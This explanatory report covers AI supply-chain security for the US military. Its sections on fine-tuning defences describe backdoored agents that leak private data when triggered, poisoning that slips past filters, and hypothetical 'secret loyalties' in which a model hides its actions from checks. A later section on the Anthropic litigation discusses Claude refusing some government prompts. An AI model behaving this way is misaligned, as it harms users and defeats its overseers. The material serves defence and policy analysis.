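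NCSC-NZ's guidance puts more weight on checking the data itself. It advises organisations to keep outside data on an isolated system and scan it for malicious content and signs of poisoning before letting it into their own networks. Scanning should catch malware hidden in a file and crude poison such as strings of nonsense. It is less likely to catch poison written as ordinary-looking prose, and Hu and colleagues found that their less conspicuous kind of poison was also more effective.

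The same guidance suggests training several models on different data and comparing their answers. In the imaginary tool, if one vision model missed a launcher with a painted roof and another found it, the disagreement could alert the analyst even if nobody knew about the trigger. The method costs more, as NCSC-NZ acknowledges, and it fails if both models were trained on the same poisoned dataset. A bill of materials could help by showing whether two models from different companies share a dataset.

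Another defence is to have a language model rewrite the training text before use. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes this partly because nobody yet knows how to effectively remove a backdoor that a deployed model learned in fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues tested rewriting on several kinds of poison. It removed the strange strings that cause gibberish, but it preserved the meaning of about two-thirds of the planted false claims, since a good paraphrase of a false claim repeats it.

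In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the framework to cover data poisoning and the data used to develop a system. The Pentagon must then impose the resulting practices on its contractors. But the law also orders the defence secretary to weigh the security benefits against slower AI development and deployment.

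The Pentagon could demand signed records for labelled military images without much delay, because the number of images is manageable and a contractor knows who worked on them. It could reasonably refuse a dataset that came without such records and order another. But switching to another supplier's foundation model may not change the web pages used to train it. No company, American or foreign, could prove that every page was harmless, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban on foundation models.

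## Buying a foundation model built by someone else

No developer can prove that every page its model was trained on was harmless, so the Pentagon has to decide whether to trust the finished model. The checks it can run depend on whether it has the model's weights or can only query the model on someone else's computer.

### Weights on a server, or access to a service

The Pentagon can have a model's weights installed on a server that it or a contractor controls. Open-weight models always allow this, and the developer of a closed model may agree to it. The model then stays the same until someone replaces the file. The developer can't do that remotely, but a system administrator or an intruder who got into the server could. An agency can catch a replacement by regularly comparing the file's checksum with the one it recorded when it approved the model.

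Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour, though. An application usually sends the model standing instructions along with each question. An engineer could add one sentence to those instructions to make the imaginary image-analysis tool stop mentioning a type of vehicle, and the checksum of the weights would still match.

The alternative is to buy access to a model that the vendor or a cloud company runs. The Pentagon sends questions and receives answers but never holds the weights. Whoever operates the service can install new weights, rewrite the standing instructions, add a filter or send easy questions to a cheaper model. A contract can require the vendor to keep a particular version running and to give notice of changes, but the Pentagon has no model file to check. It has to trust the vendor or keep asking the same test questions and watch for changes in the answers.

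Many arrangements fall in between, with a vendor's weights running in a part of a cloud company's data centre reserved for government work. Who can change the model then depends on who holds the administrator accounts and who approves updates. Anthropic's ability to alter Claude was at issue in the case described in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

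A new version of a model is also harder to check than a new version of ordinary software, whose source code engineers can compare line by line. Further training changes billions of weights by small amounts, and nobody can tell from those changes how the model will behave. The developer may have added new web pages to the training data or hired new labellers since the last version. Good test results for the old model are therefore only weak evidence about the new one.

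Refusing updates isn't a good answer, because the old model keeps its known weaknesses while rivals improve. In the speech that The Record reports, General Caine said the government had to write better contracts, since the present ones suit fixed hardware better than software that changes continuously and needs regular security updates. Official testing is slower still. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence authorisation act, notes that the 2026 act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing models and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Developers release new frontier models many times a year, so some versions in use at the start of this work will be retired before it ends.

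The act counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the Pentagon use it each year, so a specialised targeting model with 40 users could fall outside the definition. When a developer updates a commercial model, the military version may have to be tuned and tested again. The Pentagon had begun to deploy such versions by September 2026, according to Vincent.

### How a finished model can be compromised

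Suppose the contractor behind the imaginary tool downloads an open-weight model to answer the analyst's typed questions, fine-tunes it on old intelligence reports, and delivers the result. The model might already contain a backdoor, either from poisoned web pages or from the developer. The fine-tuning examples might add one. The contractor might have downloaded an altered copy that someone posted under a trusted name. An employee of the developer or the contractor might have used legitimate access to tamper with the model.

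In 2023, Mithril Security, a French company, showed how an altered copy of a model could be passed off as the original. It edited the weights of GPT-J, an older open-weight model, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered other questions normally. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name of GPT-J's developer, EleutherAI, with one letter missing. On a standard benchmark, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%.

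In *AI Integrity*, a report on secret changes to AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) give direct changes to weights lower priority because they are relatively easy to detect. Their examples are crude: setting weights to zero, which is visible in the file, and adding random noise, which makes the model measurably worse. Mithril's edit did neither. They worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it for the real one. They recommend checksums and digital signatures at each stage of development, which would expose a swap but not an earlier compromise.

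Insiders have an advantage in attacking the later stages of training. Banerjee and Aarne say the data for these stages comes mostly from private sources, and they think companies probably check it less strictly than web pages. An insider can also study the company's filters and write examples that get past them. They rate foreign states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, though a state may recruit an insider. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and have plausible reasons for unusual access. According to Lawfare, the 2026 defence act orders the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

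Banerjee and Aarne also sort attacks by what the altered model does. Sabotage makes the model less capable or less efficient, which ordinary benchmarks should reveal. They considered sabotage unlikely for the time being, partly because AI was not yet essential to developing weapons. But Maven's role in the war with Iran suggests that an enemy may already have a strong enough motive.

An ideologically biased model consistently slants its answers on political subjects. Researchers have measured this bias in existing models, and it is fairly easy to find because it shows up whenever someone asks about those subjects. Agreeing on what a neutral answer would be is much harder, and Banerjee and Aarne expect government tests of bias to become politicised.

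Backdoors are harder to find. Experimenters have planted them many times, and Banerjee and Aarne cite one case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator used text planted in public code repositories to get past the safety limits of R1, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained on that text. This is probably the closest public example of a complete attack on a commercial model through its web data. But nobody trained a version of R1 without the planted text for comparison, so it is hard to know how much the text contributed. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a hypothetical drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking, then refuses to attack. The technique exists, but they give no example of anyone using it on a real weapon.

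Secret loyalties are a predicted threat. A model with one would serve the attacker's interests without needing a trigger and would decide for itself when to act and how to avoid suspicion. For example, it might understate an enemy's strength only in assessments that nobody was likely to check. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence to do this but might soon acquire them. Capabilities are changing so fast that the Pentagon shouldn't count on that limitation for long.

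### "Malice in Agentland"

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a contractor's own clean fine-tuning would remove a backdoor from a model it had downloaded. It also tested two other ways to plant a backdoor. The team, based mainly at the American software company ServiceNow, worked with agents that use software tools or browse websites. The backdoor made an agent send private information to an attacker's server whenever a trigger appeared in what it was reading.

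In one set of experiments, the attacker supplied some of the fine-tuning examples. In another, the attacker published a base model with a backdoor, and the developer fine-tuned it on clean data. In the third, the developer used a common method of saving money, training a smaller model on recordings of a large "teacher" model performing tasks. The attacker hid instructions in a web page or tool that the teacher used. When the teacher followed them, its mistake became a training example.

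The team tested the agents on τ-Bench, where they handle customers' requests to a shop or an airline, and on WebArena, where they complete tasks on websites. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent leaked the information when the trigger was present.

| How the attacker planted the backdoor | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning examples | 97.1% (100 examples, 2.5% of the data) | 99.1% (454 examples, 1%) |
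| Backdoored base model, then clean fine-tuning | above 90% | 100% |
| Hidden instructions to the teacher | 100% (200 examples, 5%) | 91.7% (1,242 examples, 2.3%) |

The result for the backdoored base model matters most to a contractor choosing what to download. On τ-Bench, the researchers fine-tuned the model on up to 5,000 clean examples. On WebArena, they used the original dataset with every poisoned example removed, and the backdoor still worked every time. They had poisoned half of the base model's original training examples for τ-Bench and a quarter for WebArena. A hostile developer could poison that much of its own data, though an outsider could hardly slip that much into another company's.

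Training that rewards success didn't help either. The team took an agent with a backdoor and rewarded it only for completing clean tasks. Its success rate on normal work rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack rate only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. An agent can leak a customer's details and still complete the order, so rewarding completion doesn't penalize the leak.

Poisoned fine-tuning examples had little effect below a sharp threshold. On τ-Bench, 40 examples had no effect and 80 caused a leak in 1% of tasks, but 100 caused one in 97%. A contractor who removed most of the poison might therefore be safe or might gain almost nothing, depending on how much the attacker had planted. The best of the four screening programs the team tried caught 69.3% of the examples from the poisoned web pages, with no false alarms. More than 370 remained, well over the 225 that the researchers had found were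 needed for any effect on WebArena.

Hidden instructions can also trick an agent that nobody has poisoned, so the team tested the smaller model without the poisoned training. The same instructions fooled it in 17% of tasks on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, which means that training on the teacher's mistakes had made the model much more vulnerable.

All these agents did civilian work, and the largest had 32 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to a frontier model in a military headquarters. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that if an isolated network would block the leak, an attacker could choose another action, such as deleting data or changing someone's permissions. When they tried to make an agent go to the attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which any user would notice.

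### Chinese models in American products

ServiceNow's researchers ran most of their experiments on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. This illustrates how common it has become to use Qwen, though it is not evidence about what ServiceNow sells. American companies have also used Qwen in commercial products. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on it for its customer-service agent.

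A Chinese model could reach the Pentagon through several firms even if none of them hid anything. A start-up fine-tunes Qwen to summarise foreign-language documents and sells the result under its own brand. A defence contractor adds the start-up's model to the imaginary tool, and the Pentagon's contract names only the contractor. By then the weights are on a server in Virginia, in a product that two American companies have worked on.

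The evidence that military products are built on Chinese models is mostly indirect. Chinese models are popular enough that some contractors have probably at least tried them, but contractors generally don't have to publish what their models are built on. No American military system in service appears to have been publicly traced to a Chinese base model.

There is better evidence of military staff using a Chinese service. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot for at least two days before officials began blocking it. Their questions went to servers in China. Downloaded weights don't send anything to their developer by themselves, so an agency can keep its questions private by running them on its own closed network. It still has to worry about what the model learned in training.

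### What tests of DeepSeek have found

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with leading American ones. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting around safety limits, that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many of the Chinese government's inaccurate or misleading claims as the American models did.

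These findings are good reasons to keep the tested models out of an intelligence tool. Such a tool reads text that enemies have written, so an agent that obeys planted instructions is dangerous even if its developer meant no harm. However, the findings aren't evidence of a backdoor. Weak safety training is enough to explain the first two. The political slant is unsurprising from a company whose government regulates what chatbots may say, and anyone who asks the right questions can see it. DeepSeek has since released newer models, so the percentages describe the models of 2025.

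In November 2025 CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the request contained no politically sensitive terms. The figure rose to 27.2% when the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The location had nothing to do with the programming task, but mentioning it changed the quality of the code, much as a backdoor trigger would. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had done this on purpose, and suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line.

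That explanation seems more plausible than sabotage, since a saboteur would probably want a bigger effect and a less conspicuous trigger. But accidental flaws are just as much of a problem for the engineer who receives the code, and a procurement official can reject a model for writing insecure code without proving that anyone intended it.

An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) warns of subtler influence, such as a model that leaves inconvenient facts out of a summary of events in the South China Sea. It argues that where accuracy matters, the Pentagon should not trust a model whose training data it can't verify. Omissions are harder to spot than slanted answers. But applied strictly, the rule would also exclude the leading American models.

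### What the law bans

Congress banned DeepSeek by name in the defence authorisation act for 2026. Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove from its systems any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese company behind it. The ban also covers successor models and AI from firms that High Flyer owns, funds or supports. Contractors may not use any of this AI on Pentagon contracts. The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, national security testing, certain military operations and "mission critical functions". The act also prohibits intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press.

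The ban does not automatically cover other Chinese developers. Under the wording reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the secretary "shall consider" guidance to exclude models from other companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The ban extends to contractors' use of Qwen only if the secretary decides that it poses a risk and issues the guidance. Several summaries describe the ban more broadly. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) both describe a ban on AI systems from those four countries, and Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* interprets the definition of banned AI equally broadly.

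In practice, the difference may be smaller. Freshfields expects that contractors and their suppliers will have to certify that they comply, and could face a fraud case if they are wrong. A cautious contractor whose lawyers have read one of the broader summaries may well avoid every Chinese model.

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its register of Chinese military companies, which then had 188 names. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* reports that a ban on direct Pentagon contracts with listed companies took effect that month. Alibaba sued, and a judge temporarily stopped the Pentagon from applying a rule about lobbyists to the company. For every other purpose, officials must still treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company, according to the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026),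 a July memo to contracting officers.

A ban on direct contracts has little effect on the use of open-weight models, since a start-up can download Qwen without paying Alibaba or signing anything with it. From June 2027 a further ban will stop the Pentagon from buying listed companies' goods and services through other firms, but it exempts components. It is unclear whether a free model inside an American product would count as a component.

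Section 1532 is similarly hard to apply when one model is derived from another. DeepSeek has released versions of Meta's Llama that it trained on R1's answers. The ban presumably covers them because DeepSeek developed them, even though the base model is American. If an American company trained its own model on R1's answers, it could reasonably claim to be the developer, although the training data would have come from a model that the Pentagon is barred from using.

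Congress may add reporting duties. By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A draft section from the House Armed Services Committee would set up a Pentagon programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A separate Senate proposal would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). An incident programme could help if one agency noticed odd behaviour in a model that other agencies were also using.

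### What a buyer can check

The simplest check is to ask the model many questions and study the answers. If testers ask 10,000 questions and find no bad answers, they can be 95% confident that the model goes wrong on fewer than about three in 10,000 questions of the same kind, because (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 is about 0.05. If 100,000 users each asked ten questions a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 300 bad answers daily.

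The bigger problem is that the result holds only for questions "of the same kind", and an attacker will choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to think of. A model that fails only when it reads a particular unit's code name could pass all 10,000 questions and then fail every time that name appears.

A buyer who has a model's weights can compare them with those of a reference model. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a contractor's supposedly original model that closely matches Qwen almost certainly came from it. This test of lineage is much more reliable than a questionnaire. It doesn't work if a company trained a separate model on Qwen's answers, because the two sets of weights needn't be similar. The test also can't show that Qwen itself is uncompromised, since nobody outside Alibaba has a version known to be clean.

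Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model can also help in looking for a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues tried a method called Watch the Weights on their backdoored models. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the few main directions in which the weights changed. It then measures how strongly ordinary inputs activate those directions and raises an alarm when a new input falls outside that range. The method caught every attack, but it also raised the alarm on 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of harmless WebArena tasks, which would make it useless to an analyst.

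The false alarms occurred because the examples that defined "normal" poorly matched the tasks that followed. On τ-Bench, most of the examples were general uses of software tools, so honest airline requests looked abnormal. A contractor with better examples might get far fewer false alarms. However, intelligence analysts ask different questions in each crisis, and the monitor would be least reliable when the questions were new.

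Researchers at Norway's defence research institute had more success with a much smaller model, which looks for cyberattacks in records of network traffic. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each feature of a record contributed to the model's classification and grouped records with similar patterns. Records containing the trigger formed their own group, in which one feature had an abnormally strong influence. The team could then cut the connections responsible without harming the model's normal performance.

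The program had about 10,500 weights, while even a small language model has billions. The method also needs data that already contains the trigger, though 1% of the records was enough in the Norwegian experiments. A contractor who still has the poisoned training data could meet that condition, but not one who has only downloaded a finished model.

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner for language models that doesn't require this. Models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of what it has memorised, then tests those fragments as possible triggers. Microsoft tried it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs access to the weights, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that made a coding agent introduce a different subtle flaw each time would be harder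 to detect.

Høyheim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that nobody can guarantee a model is free of backdoors. In a well-known proof of this kind, which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2022, a dishonest trainer builds a digital signature check into the model, and the backdoor opens only for an input that carries a valid signature. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find such an input, which standard cryptography makes practically impossible. For some simple kinds of model, the proof holds even if the inspector can see all the weights. This rules out any test that could certify every model as clean. The proof doesn't show that every real backdoor is this well hidden, though, and an attacker who poisons web pages has much less control than one who trains the model.

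Inspecting the fine-tuning data doesn't always work either. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which the poisoned examples look so innocent that a language model failed to filter them out even when told exactly how the attack worked. In another experiment, a model learned both a trigger and a harmful response by generalising from examples that contained neither.

Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend combining checks on data and models with monitoring that can block harmful actions while the model is in use. An agency can also scan the weights when a better method appears, if it holds them or its contract gives its inspectors access to them. Otherwise, it can only ask the vendor more questions.

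## The legal power to exclude a supplier, and the Anthropic case

An agency that doubts a vendor's answers can stop buying from that vendor, but the Pentagon may still receive the vendor's product inside another one, as it received Claude inside Maven. Two federal laws therefore let the defence secretary exclude a named supplier from contracts and subcontracts, after a formal finding usually called a supply chain risk designation. In March 2026 the Pentagon used both laws against Anthropic. By the end of September a court in California had set aside one designation and an appeals court in Washington had upheld the other.

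### Two laws with similar wording

Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier. Congress granted this power in January 2011, and Lawfare traces it to an attack in which a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into the Pentagon's classified networks. Instruction 5200.44, the 2012 rule that also covers trusted foundries, described the danger as "sabotage or subversion" by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Both the Pentagon and civilian agencies can use Section 4713 of Title 41, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

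Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained the 2011 law in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit explained the 2018 act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Section 3252 (2011) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
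| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" a system | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" a product or the information on it |
| What the law covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons, and technology bought to go into them | Information technology products more generally |
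| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, plus the types of purchase affected |
| Notice to the supplier | The law requires none in advance | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Court review | Anthropic sued in a federal district court under general administrative law | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

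The litigation depended largely on the wording in the first three rows. "Any person" could be a friendly American company, while an "adversary" has to be some kind of enemy. Similarly, a company can manipulate its own product for good reasons, but subverting or degrading a system means harming it.

The 2018 act gives the supplier more protection before the decision. Judge Lin presumed that Congress left such protection out of the 2011 law because most adversaries are foreign and have no right to due process. The 2011 law relies instead on checks inside the government. The secretary must consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which milder measures the Pentagon considered and why they wouldn't work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence.

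Neither section lets the defence secretary ban a supplier from the whole government. According to Lawfare, a government-wide ban under the 2018 act would require separate orders from the defence secretary, the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence, after a process that includes 30 days' notice to the company.

### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, from March 2025. In July 2025, after lengthy security vetting, Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

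In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably by itself, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it preferred.

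On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation, according to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court. On 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary (now titled secretary of war), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

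The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it. Michael wrote the memo justifying the designation after that announcement, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth made determinations under both laws on 3 March. Anthropic received a notice the next day but, according to its brief to the D.C. Circuit (2026), did not receive the determination under the 2018 act until 19 March.

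The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The California court dates this order to 5 March, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March.

### The Pentagon's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Michael's four-page memo is the only analysis behind the designation under the 2011 law. It makes a technical argument and an argument about trust.

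The technical argument begins with the difficulty of seeing inside a model. Michael wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. The model might also "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

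On trust, Michael wrote that the risk grew as the negotiations went on. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", used the talks for publicity and become hostile in the press. He added that its leadership had questioned a use of Claude during active operations that he thought the existing contract clearly permitted.

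Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public-sector work responded to the technical points in sworn statements. They said that once Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it can't access, change or shut down the model, or see what users type. The weights are fixed, so the model can't change on its own. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Claude Gov does include a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which was only a promise in a contract.

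The government produced no evidence against this account, and its case changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were saying that the danger was a future version poisoned by Anthropic, and that real-time access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

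There is better technical support for that narrower fear than Michael gave in his memo. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon already tested each model on realistic tasks and had offered no evidence that such tests would miss a deliberate change. But the experiments with poisoned agents suggest that a model with a backdoor could well pass them. The same is true of any developer's model, which is a difficulty for the Pentagon. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" AI.

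Anthropic's account is also limited because, while the two red lines were contractual, other restrictions are part of the model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of written principles and to refuse some tasks altogether, such as helping to make biological weapons. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The CDC was using the commercial version rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Judge Lin considered this a minor fault that the company had dealt with promptly. The appeals court took such refusals as evidence that Anthropic's choices could stop Claude from doing what a government user asked.

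The points about trust were also disputed. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. An official might reasonably dislike having to call a vendor during a crisis, though Anthropic had offered this to relax its policy. On the January operation, Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use in question, and nobody identified anything the company had done to stop it.

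### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August.

On the definition, Judge Lin held that the 2011 law targets covert acts and hacking, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms is doing neither. The government argued that Anthropic's public hostility and its question about the operation made later sabotage more likely, but she found no evidence for this. If stubborn bargaining or awkward questions could make a vendor a potential adversary, the law would not limit the secretary's power.

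The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but neither the record nor the six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any alternatives. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract, rather than from the undersecretary for intelligence. Michael said a reorganisation had made the research office responsible for assessing AI suppliers, but did not say that the Pentagon had amended its regulation.

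Judge Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Michael finished the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as hostile, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. From April, several agencies discussed or began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with cybersecurity uses. Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act also implied that the country needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with a fear that its maker was a saboteur.

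The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers also conceded that the designation under the 2011 law didn't stop contractors from using Claude for civilian work, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

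Judge Lin also ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing. The decision still allowed the Pentagon to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another vendor. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded presidential authority, and some of its claims against individual agencies.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The challenge to the designation under the 2018 act went to the D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi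 Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

On 25 September Katsas, joined by Rao, ruled for the Pentagon. The majority read the 2018 definition as covering any case where someone, friend or enemy, might shape how a product is built or works and so deny the user something it could otherwise do. Anthropic deliberately builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The majority did not doubt that the company acted "with noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

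Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using models "trapped in amber". This fairly answers the argument about fixed weights. The majority also thought the dispute over the January operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

The majority accepted that milder measures would not have been enough. Hegseth could have asked each main contractor how it used Claude and barred only the risky uses, but in the majority's view that would have meant delay, expense and uncertainty, so "a clean break" was reasonable.

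Anthropic also complained that the Pentagon had claimed urgency to avoid giving advance notice. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The Pentagon had supplied its reasons on 19 March and Anthropic had responded, but Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

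Henderson's reading explains why the list includes the word "maliciously", which would matter little if innocent manipulation were enough. The majority's best textual evidence is that Congress chose the broader phrase "any person" over the 2011 wording, "an adversary", although "any person" could simply mean that an American saboteur counts as well as a foreign one.

### Where the courts disagree

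The laws' different definitions explain much of the split. A company can manipulate its product without being an adversary or subverting anything, so Anthropic could fall outside the 2011 law's definition but within the 2018 act's. The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower 2011 definition.

The definitions do not fully explain the different rulings. Both laws require a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Judge Lin looked for evidence that Hegseth had considered any and found only boilerplate, while the majority accepted that a narrower measure would have been slow and uncertain. The 2011 law, however, also requires the Pentagon to explain the alternatives to Congress.

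The courts also disagreed about what constitutional due process required. Judge Lin saw no emergency that justified acting before giving Anthropic a hearing. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which faulted the Pentagon for not hearing the Chinese company Hesai before finalising its place on the register of Chinese military companies. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit majority held that the need to move quickly justified a hearing afterwards. That need is debatable, since the Pentagon had given itself up to 180 days to remove the software.

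The courts disagreed most sharply over retaliation. The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for its opinions, and both courts agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech and that the designation harmed the company. They disagreed about whether the speech caused the designation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which rests on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when Anthropic refused the clause.

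Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same history. The Pentagon had worked under the two contractual restrictions for two years, during which it praised Claude and gave Anthropic high security clearances. It first raised a possible supply chain risk after newspapers had reported the dispute. Trump and Hegseth then attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology, and Michael's memo listed hostility in the press among the reasons for the designation.

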